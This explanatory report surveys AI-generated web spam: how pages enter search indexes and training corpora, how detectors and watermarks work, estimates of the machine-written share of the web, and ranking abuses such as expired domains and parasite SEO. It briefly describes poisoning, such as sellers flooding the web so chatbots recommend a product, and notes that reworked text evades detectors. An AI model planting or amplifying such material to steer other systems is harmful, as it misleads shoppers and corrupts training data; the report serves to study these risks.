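# AI-Generated Web Spam: How Machine-Written Pages, Fake Reviews and Search Ranking Affect Commerce and AI Training

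## What AI spam is, and how it might contaminate shopping and AI training

AI spam is material written by a language model and published mainly to win search rankings, advertising money or sales, not to serve readers. It includes articles, product listings, reviews and sometimes whole shops. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to use one to write a fluent page in seconds. People worry that misleading rankings and reviews will lead shoppers to buy worse things, and that AI systems trained on the same web will take in the spam and get worse. Judging either worry requires knowing how a page reaches readers, makes money and ends up in a model's training data.

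### How a page reaches readers, earns money and enters a model

Because there is no central list of web pages, a search engine finds them with a crawler, a program that downloads a page, extracts its links and follows them to other pages. Google's guide to how search works explains that site owners can also submit a list of their pages, though Google does not crawl every page it discovers. Software then analyses the text, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group. It may store the result in the index, a database that Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages. When someone types a query, the search engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank, so anyone who wants one has to earn it or manipulate the ranking.

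In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reduced ranking to two quantities, relevance and importance. Relevance is how well the words on a page match the query. In the standard formula, a word's score rises with its share of the page and its rarity across the collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of the collection's 40 pages, its score is 6/30 × 40/4, or 2. Importance is a page's general popularity, which search engines infer from links. PageRank, Google's original algorithm, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. Modern ranking uses far more than these two quantities, but early web spam is easiest to understand as an attempt to inflate them. A page's owner has complete control over its words and can buy or build links to it.

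A page with visitors can show ads, for which advertisers pay a small sum per view or click. It can also carry affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission when a reader follows one and buys something, or it can sell goods directly. Spaniol's 2009 lecture slides, *Web Spam*, list ads, affiliate programmes and passing on visitors among the ways spammers make money. Many honest publishers also rely on this kind of income, and Google's spam policies allow properly marked affiliate links. But ad revenue rises with visits and hardly depends on whether visitors find the page useful.

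The route into an AI model starts with a different crawler, run by Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes a new archive of the web roughly every month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. AI developers filter such archives into a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. The Allen Institute for AI described this process for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives running to the end of 2024. They removed sites on a spam blocklist, pages with common spam phrases or heavy internal repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, so that the developers could drop the worst and repeat the best several times.

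None of those steps checks whether a person or a machine wrote the page, and the classifier learned to recognize good text partly from chatbot conversations. The training data also includes very recent pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports processing Common Crawl data up to October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Machine-written text, AI spam, pollution and poisoning

Arguments about all this often merge four notions:

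- *Machine-written text* is text that a language model produced wholly or mostly, whatever its quality or purpose.
- *AI spam* is machine-written material that someone publishes mainly for rankings, advertising money or sales. The advertising industry has a neighbouring term, AI slop, for low-value content that people mass-produce with AI to make money, with little human input.
- *Pollution* is an effect that nobody intends: material made for one purpose contaminates the web or a training corpus.
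- *Poisoning* is a deliberate act. Somebody places material so that an AI system which takes it in will behave as that person wants.

These definitions depend mainly on purpose, as they did before language models. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spamming as deliberate action to win a page more relevance or importance than its true value merits. Google now forbids "scaled content abuse", the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, separated "spamming with AI", where AI is the spammer's tool, from "spamming into AI", where the spammer corrupts the data an AI system learns from or works on. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone who runs a farm of advertising pages and has no interest in AI systems does not fit easily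 into this scheme. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, attribute the spread of machine-written text largely to economic incentives rather than coordinated intent. If they are right, most of any harm this text does to AI systems is unintended.

If an engineer has a model draft an article on heat pumps, checks every figure and publishes it because the neighbours keep asking about them, the article is machine-written but not spam. Dolezal and colleagues likewise count help for people writing in a second language among the good uses. The article might still pollute a training corpus if training on machine-written text turns out to harm models regardless of the text's quality.

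People also write poor articles. In 2010 Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, spent about forty hours writing for Demand Media, a company that commissioned articles to match popular searches. Spangler described the work in *In Demand* (2010), published in Columbia Journalism Review. The first article, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and paid $15. Spangler spoke to no doctors, relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company, and judged the result "possibly wrong". Whether the article was spam depends on how one interprets the company's purpose, but it was not AI spam, so a filter that detects only machine-written text would miss it.

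A fake review is one that does not reflect a real customer's experience, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a customer uses a kettle for a month and has a chatbot tidy the grammar of their review, the review is genuine. It remains genuine even if the chatbot rewrites it completely, though the text is then machine-written. A five-star review typed by hand is fake if the writer never owned the kettle. A detector, meaning a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, can therefore flag the genuine review and pass the fake one.

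AI spam can also spread errors by accident. Suppose a content farm, a business that produces articles in bulk to match popular searches, uses a model to write ten thousand health pages, and one of them gives a wrong dose. A chatbot that repeats the error does the same harm as if a saboteur had planted it, but this is pollution rather than poisoning because the error was unintended. The difference affects the remedy, since the farm will probably give up when the advertising money stops, and a saboteur will not. A seller who floods the web with machine-written praise so that chatbots recommend a product is both polluting and poisoning. Google's definition of spam now covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results.

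### Web spam before language models

*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) dates web spam to the arrival of search engines in the 1990s. One of the oldest tricks was keyword stuffing, which raised a page's relevance score by repeating the target words. Other spammers added whole dictionaries to a page so that it would match rare queries. To get past filters for plain repetition, spammers inserted keywords into copied news articles or joined sentences from several sources. The resulting prose was clearly bad, as in one example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's paper, which begins "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing".

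Spammers build link farms, networks of pages that link densely to one another, to make pages look important to ranking algorithms. The algorithms may then give these pages high scores even if, as *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (2012) points out, their content has nothing to do with the query. Link farms had once cost too much to be worthwhile, but by 2005 cheap domain names and hosting had made them very common. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the content on the web was spam, based on three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003 in which spam made up 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites. The samples were small, and the people checking them may have defined spam differently. Still, anyone who measures AI spam today should compare it with a figure like that rather than with zero.

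Review spam grew alongside online shops in the early 2000s. To save effort, spammers often posted the same review many times with small changes. Ferrara describes how researchers used these near-duplicates to train software to spot fake reviews.

Content farms around 2010 paid people to write text that was readable but little more. In August 2010, Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, was adding 5,700 items a day with the help of 10,000 freelancers, who were typically paid $15 an article, according to CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010). The company used algorithms and search data to work out what people wanted to know and what advertisers would pay for. This process led one writer, Spangler, to draft instructions for "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies".

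Demand Media's margins were thin. CBS News, in *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*, divided a year's content revenue of $107.7 million by 2 million pieces and got about $54 per piece per year. The company's own projection was lower. It expected to get back $1.58 for every dollar it had spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008, or about $24 on a $15 article. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a crude average over everything the company had online and the second is a forecast for a single batch. The company lost $22 million in 2009.

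In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push down sites that copied others or added little value. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said the change affected 11.8% of queries. It named no targets, but the Los Angeles Times article *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) tied the change to content farms such as eHow. That October Demand Media told its writers to expect fewer eHow assignments for the "foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011).

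At 2026 prices, a language model can write an article of that sort for a few cents at most. If a page earns half a cent per visit, a $15 article needs 3,000 visits to pay for itself, while a two-cent article needs four. The media scholar Clay Shirky told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2010 that a business like Demand Media would at some point reach a limit, because not every question is worth paying a writer to answer. Cheap text extends that limit to questions that only a handful of people ask. But a page still needs hosting and a place in the rankings, so the cost of attracting a visitor has probably fallen much less than the cost of producing a page.

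Easily generated, fluent text also removed two warning signs of spam, duplication and clumsy wording. Search engines group near-identical pages, corpus builders delete copies, and both have long had filters for keyword-stuffed or garbled text. These defences catch little when a model can write a thousand different, grammatical articles on one subject. The same is true of reviews. Some similarity in meaning remains. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites their detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were on average 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other websites were. But this is a tendency across many pages, and it is much weaker evidence against any single page than a copied paragraph used to be.

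### The contamination argument

The fear that AI spam will degrade both shopping and AI rests on five premises:

1. Much new web text is machine-written spam.
2. Search rankings and advertising auctions reward it.
3. Fake reviews and product listings distort what people buy.
4. The same material reaches AI systems, as sources for their answers and as training text.
5. Those systems then get worse or more uniform, and their output returns to the web.

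The fifth premise is that AI output feeds back into AI training. Dolezal and colleagues expect models trained on newly crawled pages to take in a great deal of machine-written, less varied text. They think this means model collapse is no longer only a theoretical concern. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. They leave open whether it occurs when the text comes from many different models rather than from a model's own predecessors.

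Each premise could be false independently of the others. Most new text could be machine-written but, like the heat-pump article, not be spam. Spam could fill the web but rank too low in search results for people to read it. Shoppers might recognize fake reviews, or shops might delete them in time. Filters could remove spam from a training corpus, and a model might also train on a fair amount of it without performing worse.

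The premises also don't form a simple chain. The third barely depends on search engines, since fake reviews mislead shoppers on a shop's own site. The fourth covers two routes. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers will mostly find pages that rank well, so spam has to rank well to reach it. But a crawler that gathers training text can collect a page that no searcher has ever opened.

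## How machine-written text is detected, and how much of the web it makes up

The first premise of the contamination argument is that much new web text is machine-written spam. Nobody can count such pages directly, because web pages carry no reliable record of who or what wrote them. Researchers instead run a sample of pages through a detector and report the share it flags. Published shares range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers chose to count different things and partly because detectors make mistakes.

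### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, programs trained on texts of known origin to tell human writing from language-model writing. Pangram, a company whose detectors are used in every count below, built its free version, Open Pangram, by further training a small language model on human-written, AI-edited and fully AI-generated texts. Open Pangram returns a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI), and the user decides which scores to flag. Pangram's commercial service splits long texts into segments, scores each segment and combines the scores into a verdict, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

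A classifier detects habits of wording, many of them too faint for a reader to notice. Some are clear across a large amount of text. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. People also use "notably", so a single instance proves nothing, but a few hundred words contain many such small clues.

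The other main method needs no labelled examples. It tests how predictable a text is to a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability as it works through a text. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here n is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came in position i. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose probable words, so machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human writing. But perplexity also depends on the subject. An article on a rare beetle is hard to predict whoever wrote it. To account for this, Binoculars, a free detector, uses two related models and compares the text's perplexity with a cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly one model predicts the other's predictions for the same text. A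 low ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

The detector Binoculars does much worse on real web pages than on test sets. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that it caught about 73% of the machine-written English texts in a standard benchmark. They estimate that its flags were hardly better than chance on millions of English web pages.

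General-purpose chatbots can now also detect machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 language models one document at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts, as many as Pangram's best detector. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents, while Pangram flagged none. Another of the new models cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's list price, so estimates of how much of the web is machine-written may soon stop relying on specialized detectors.

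### Short, edited and disguised text

Both the classifiers and the predictability tests add up weak clues, and a short text contains too few of them. When Dolezal and colleagues tried Binoculars on passages of one to ten words, it caught 61.6% of the machine-written ones but also flagged 35% of the human ones. At 11 to 50 words it caught 96.6% and still flagged 17.9% of the human passages. Above 50 words it made almost no mistakes. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tested detectors on scientific writing, found that the accuracy of Pangram 4, a commercial detector from 2026, also depended heavily on length. The paper's own detectors did better, catching more than 80% of mathematical proofs and 88% of prose passages under 100 words.

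Visokay and colleagues left out every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. A customer's review may be only twenty words long, so their figures exclude standalone reviews and comments, which is a serious limit for anyone interested in commerce.

Human writing edited by a language model is hard to classify because it is unclear what the right answer would be. Desai and colleagues counted a human text as AI prose if it had passed through a language model at all, and in one of their test sets the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's labels require heavier editing. Detection rates rise with the amount of editing. In one set of polished texts in *SnapJudge*, Open Pangram's underlying model caught 65% of those with major changes, 13% of those with minor changes and 8% of those with the slightest changes. A genuine review that a chatbot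 has tidied will usually pass as human, if it is long enough to test.

The choice of detector can matter more than the score above which it flags text as machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on academic texts that a model had edited. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share that Pangram missed from 10.5% to 13.8%, while GPTZero missed about 38% at every setting.

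People can also rework machine-written text to hide its origin. In *IdeaLens* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 97.8% of one group of machine-written texts and Open Pangram's model caught 88.3%. On 200 texts of the same kind that had been reworked this way, Pangram 4's rate fell to 78.5% and the Open Pangram model's fell to zero. Spammers who expect a detector have a reason to do this, while most small businesses that publish a chatbot's draft do not, so counts of machine-written text may be too low for spam in particular.

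### Watermarks and signed records

Unlike a detector, which guesses at a text's origin afterwards, a watermark is added while the model is writing. In one design, the program uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves, differently for each word, and favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many words fall in the favoured half. For a human writer, about half will. Suppose the watermarked model hits it 70% of the time. In a text of 200 words that gives about 140 hits, a number a person would reach by chance roughly once in a hundred million texts. In 20 words it gives 14 hits, which one human text in 17 would also reach, so watermarks, too, fail on short reviews.

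A watermark could reduce false accusations to almost nothing on long texts. But it identifies only the output of models whose developers chose to add one, and a spammer can download a model that has none. Rewriting the text also gradually removes the watermark. A number of countries have passed laws requiring text watermarks, but Dolezal and colleagues call these watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that the laws will be adequate.

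They suggest verifying human origin instead, with signed records like those of C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a history to a media file. The software or camera that produces the file records how it was made and adds a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change to the file or the record. A valid signature proves who vouched for a text and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could still have copied the words from a chatbot. A missing signature is little evidence of machine writing as long as most honest pages lack one. Signatures added now also cannot establish the origin of the billions of pages already online, so detectors are the only practical tool for measuring how much of today's web is machine-written.

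### Correcting a count for detector error

In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, knew of no conclusive finding. A jury judging one text cannot tell whether a flag is a mistake, but someone with flags for thousands of pages can subtract the expected number of mistakes from the total.

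The arithmetic needs two rates. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Flagged pages are a mixture of correct and false flags:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

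For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, ran the detector Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 1.07% of pages on .com domains in late 2022 and 9.35% in early 2026. ChatGPT had only just been released in late 2022, so nearly all the earlier flags must be mistakes, and 1.07% can serve as the false positive rate. Assuming the detector catches 95% of AI-written pages, the true share in early 2026 was (9.35 − 1.07) / (95 − 1.07), or about 8.8%.

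The assumed detection rate of 95% is high for this detector. *IdeaLens* reports an average rate of 81.8% for Open Pangram's model over 19 sets of machine-written documents, which would make the true share 10.3%. Visokay and colleagues measured 72% on a harder benchmark, which would make it 11.7%. Both estimates are rough, because the detection rates come from test texts and may not match the threshold that Bestvater and colleagues used. Misses lower the measured share, and with this detector they probably matter more than false positives, which raise it.

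The correction is also unreliable when the sample is small. Open Pangram flagged 0.76% of the .gov pages from early 2026, which is about five of 669 pages. An underlying rate anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 1.7% could produce five flags by chance. The late 2024 sample had about nine flagged .gov pages out of 545, but the difference is too small to show that American government offices used chatbots less by 2026. The false positive rate for .gov is also uncertain because it is based on about one flagged page from late 2022. Using the .com rate of 1.07% instead gives a corrected share below zero. The .gov figure supports little more than the conclusion that the flagged share was well below that of .com.

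False positive rates also vary with the kind of page. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test set. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. A developer's advertised error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector will be wrong on web pages, and researchers do better to measure mistakes on old pages of the same kind as the new pages they are studying.

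### Four counts and what they count

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl archives made between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. Open Pangram found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample, but many pages in that sample predate ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. According to the report's methodology notes, this second figure is weaker because only 10 to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. News and blog posts are more likely to have one than a plumber's home page.

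Dolezal and colleagues measured AI use on new websites with 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They used the oldest stored copy of each page and allowed only one page per host, so that large sites counted no more than small ones. They ran the longest paragraph from each page through Pangram's commercial detector, excluding paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or were not in English. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

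The highest figure comes from Graphite, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* calls a digital marketing agency. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers 55,400 English-language articles and listicles of at least 100 words from Common Crawl. The agency averaged the results of three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks). Mainly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that such articles rank badly.

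Graphite also measured its detectors' errors by running them on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and 6,000 unedited articles it generated with three recent models. Every average error rate was below 2%, and putting those rates into the formula changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point. But Graphite did not test articles that a person had reworked from an AI draft.

Visokay and colleagues made the newest and largest count, scoring 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives. They corrected for both kinds of error with a version of the formula that lets error rates vary by language, page length and type of site. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

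| Count | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Existing English pages, July 2026 | Score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, but only pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | Score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
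| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | More than half AI | Average of three | 50% |

The share of machine-written text differs most between existing pages and new ones. If a third of the pages in an archive are new, and 35% of those but none of the older pages are machine-written, machine-written pages make up less than 12% of the archive. The share is higher when only articles are counted, probably because people ask chatbots for articles more often than for other kinds of pages. It also depends on the type of publisher. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, cited by Visokay and colleagues, found AI use in only about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025.

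The amount of AI text a page needs to be counted affects estimates less than one might expect. Graphite required more than half of the text to be AI-generated, while Dolezal and colleagues also counted text written with AI assistance, yet Graphite found the higher share. Detectors rarely report a mixture of human and AI writing. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of the articles in Graphite's sample. Mixed text may be rare, or detectors may miss light editing.

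Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of pages solely in English are machine-written, over three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier in the same archive series, using the same free detector. Correcting the 10% for machine-written texts that the detector missed would raise it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the pages and in the text that each team fed to the detector. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate and then dropped pages with little remaining text, which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. Bestvater and colleagues kept the whole body text, so short or cluttered pages would mostly pass as human in their sample and lower the share. The teams also set different detection thresholds. Until someone scores the same pages both ways, the machine-written share of existing English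 pages could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

The corrected figures are also uncertain. Binoculars contributed almost nothing on web pages, so the 24% estimate depends on Open Pangram's results and on an estimate of how much machine-written text it misses. If Visokay and colleagues had included test texts similar to the detector's training data, its measured detection rate for English would have risen from about 73% to 90%, and their estimate would have dropped by roughly a fifth. They put the detection rate in other languages at only 36%, so the correction nearly triples the share of pages flagged. This makes their figure of 17% for pages without any English especially uncertain.

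Agreement between the counts is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because all of them use Pangram's detectors. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the company's commercial model on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Both models label most pages human, so they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's free and paid models tend to miss the same texts. Pangram's results differ more from those of rival detectors. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI. Still, Graphite found a similar trend with each of its three detectors, so the rise since 2022 is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's product.

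The counts also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth in the share of existing pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Both can be true, because even if the share among new pages stays at half, the share among existing pages keeps rising as new pages replace old ones. But a constant share of new pages would normally make that rise slow, so the acceleration must come from something Graphite did not count. One candidate is pages that mix English with another language, where the annual increase more than tripled. Ordinary business pages, which are not articles, may be another.

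### The claim that 57% of the web is AI-generated

A much larger figure, 57%, circulates in the press. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* attributes it to researchers at Amazon Web Services. The figure comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which studied translation.

Thompson and colleagues built a collection of 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages, keeping only sentences that had a translation in at least one other language. Of these, 57.1% belonged to groups that existed in three or more languages. In the underlying archives, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had any counterpart in another language. Many of those English sentences may be the human-written source, because the study did not separate originals from translations. Vice's *A shocking amount of the web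 is already AI translated trash* wrongly applied the 57.1% figure to the whole web, stating that "most of the internet is translated".

The pages come from archives collected between December 2017 and February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, which also rules out the popular reading. Translation programs produced the machine-written text.

The paper found that sentences available in eight or more languages scored clearly lower on translation quality than those available in two, which points to machine translation. In languages with little text online, such translations made up a large part of all online text, and ad-driven articles were already common in these languages before large language models could write them. When the team looked up a sample of the most widely translated English sentences, most came from low-quality articles on subjects like deciding to be happy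 or tips for new boat owners. Someone had probably published these articles for advertising revenue and then translated them in bulk.

### How the text of the web has changed

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web's text changed as the machine-written share grew, by checking whether the AI share of each monthly sample correlated with several properties of its text. The clearest result was that months with more AI text had more pages with a positive tone (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match). The average positivity score of AI pages was about double that of the others, 0.70 against 0.34. Months with more AI text also had pages that were closer to one another in meaning, with a correlation of 0.47. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, but on a scale where identical texts score 1, that is the difference between 0.053 and 0.070,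 so two random pages still have very little in common.

Both results hold after correcting for the six tests the team ran. In the other four tests, the team found no significant evidence that factual errors had become more common, that writing styles had converged, that pages linked out less, or that they had become more padded. In the team's survey, 75% of American adults expected more false information and 83% expected individual styles to disappear.

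This does not prove that accuracy held up. Fifty fact-checkers each looked at claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles across 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a real decline. The style test compared three-character sequences, a crude measure of what a reader would call a voice. And since the AI share rose almost steadily over the period, anything else that changed on the web in those years would correlate with it too.

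### Machine-written pages that are not spam

None of these studies measures spam, because a detector cannot tell why someone published a page.

Spam is hard to separate from other machine-written text, even in the finding by Visokay and colleagues that looks most like evidence of it. They sorted sites by PageRank and found machine-written text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected tier and 27.5% in the least connected. The two lowest tiers account for about four-fifths of the growth in machine-written text since late 2021. Throwaway spam sites would produce that pattern, but those two tiers hold 99% of all domains, and the team's examples are a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. The gap between .com pages (29.5%) and .gov pages (5.8%) is just as ambiguous, since it could come from large numbers of advertising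 pages or from small firms using AI to write their brochures.

To measure the spam share, researchers would have to take a random sample of machine-written pages and judge each page's purpose by hand, much as was done for the spam estimates of the early 2000s. None of the four teams did this. Their counts support half of the first premise, that a large part of new web text is machine-written, but don't show how much of that text is spam.

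## How spam pages win search rankings, and what search engines do about it

A machine-written page does little harm to shoppers if nobody opens it, so the harm depends on exposure contamination, the share of top search results that is machine-written. This can be far higher or lower than the machine-written share of all pages. The second premise of the contamination argument is that search rankings and advertising auctions reward AI spam. Whether rankings reward it depends on what a search engine can observe about a page and how easily a spammer can fake it.

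### Ranking signals and how spammers fake them

Most ranking abuse exploits the evidence search engines use to rank pages: how well a page matches the query, who links to it, the reputation of the site it is on, and what users do when they see it.

A page's owner has complete control over how well the page matches a query. This helps little on a popular query, because thousands of pages match equally well and search engines use other evidence to rank them. On a rare query, such as how to descale a particular discontinued kettle, only a handful of pages may match, and one that nobody links to can come first. Most of the different queries people search for are rare. When the European Union required Google to share search data with rivals, the company's privacy filter removed over 90% of unique queries as too rare, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

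Suppose a spammer publishes 100,000 pages, each aimed at a query that three people search for each month, and a fifth of those people click. The pages get 60,000 visits a month, worth $300 at half a cent each. If the text costs two cents a page, or $2,000 in total, the spammer recovers that cost in about seven months. At Demand Media's $15 an article, the same pages would have cost $1.5 million and taken more than 400 years to pay off.

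Links are harder to fake because they sit on other people's pages, but a spammer can acquire existing links by buying an expired domain name. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it, and links to the old site then lead to the new one. Google calls this expired domain abuse if the buyer's main aim is to manipulate rankings with content of little value. One of its examples is casino content on a former elementary school's site. Parents and local newspapers linked to the school, and a ranking system that doesn't detect the change of owner will rank the casino content higher because of those links.

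A site's standing matters most for its new pages, which have no links or visitors of their own. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the other pages on its domain. That assumption is sensible for a newspaper's latest article but poor for a page of casino recommendations that an outside company has paid the newspaper to host. People in the search industry call this kind of paid hosting parasite SEO, where SEO stands for search engine optimization, the business of improving a page's rank. Hackers get the same benefit without paying when they break into a respected site and add pages to it.

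Outsiders know least about how search engines use user behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data* (2026) describes measures that would give rival search engines Google's click and view data to help them improve, which suggests that such data are valuable for ranking. A click is weak evidence that a result looked useful, and a quick return to the results suggests that it wasn't. Some sites tamper with the browser's history so that the back button no longer works. Google banned this in April 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. It classes the trick as a malicious practice that harms users. The trick would also hide users' dissatisfaction from any search engine that counts quick returns.

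### What counts as scaled content abuse

Google's policy on scaled content abuse covers mass-produced pages for rare queries if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings rather than help users. According to the policy, such abuse typically involves large amounts of unoriginal content with little or no value. Its examples include using generative AI to make many pages without adding value, copying search results, stitching together text from several sites, and spreading pages over many sites to hide how many there are.

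Suppose a transport site has a page for each of 40,000 bus stops. Software fills a template with the stop's name and next departures, so any two pages look almost the same. The site is not abusive under the definition, because someone waiting at a stop gets what they searched for. If the owner then adds a page on the best dentists near each stop, and thousands of these pages list the same five dentists, the new pages are abusive. They are made in the same way and at the same scale as the bus stop pages, but they exist to catch searches.

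A real site described in *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultancy GSQi, falls between the two. The unnamed site had over 1.5 million pages in Google's index and lost rankings in August 2026. About 85% of the pages were in the software-generated part of the site, and many of these offered only a photograph and facts about a product that were easy to find elsewhere. The site also had user contributions that looked genuine. GSQi judged the site to be a case of scaled content abuse. The losses affected the whole site, so those contributions probably became harder to find too.

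Google's spam policy lists translation as an example of abuse only when someone uses it to turn copied material into many pages of little value. A manufacturer that machine-translates its own manuals into Portuguese is helping customers who could not read them before. The bulk-translated advice articles that Thompson and colleagues found are much closer to what the policy forbids. In June 2025, Google brought its guidance into line with the policy by removing a passage about blocking all automatically translated pages from search engines.

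AI-assisted journalism is harder to classify. Suppose a local newspaper has a model draft reports on 300 council meetings from the official minutes, and an editor checks each one. An AI-text detector might flag every report, but residents learn things they would otherwise have missed. Now suppose the paper also has the model answer 5,000 questions unrelated to the town because many people search for them. Even if every answer is correct, the main purpose seems to be ranking in search results. It is unclear whether the definition covers these answers, because it describes low value as typical of the abuse without quite requiring it.

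These judgments would be the same if people, rather than a model, had written the pages. Freelancers wrote Demand Media's articles, and a company that worked the same way today could still break the rule.

### How a search engine can judge purpose

Software cannot observe why someone published a page, so it has to infer the purpose from indirect signs. Google finds violations with automated systems, including SpamBrain, which it describes as its AI-based spam-prevention system. Where needed, human reviewers also check sites, which can lead to a manual action, a penalty against all or part of a site. Google does not publish what SpamBrain looks for, but plausible signs of scaled abuse include a sudden flood of new pages, heavy use of one template, text that adds nothing to what other sites offer, and a range of subjects that no single publisher would normally cover.

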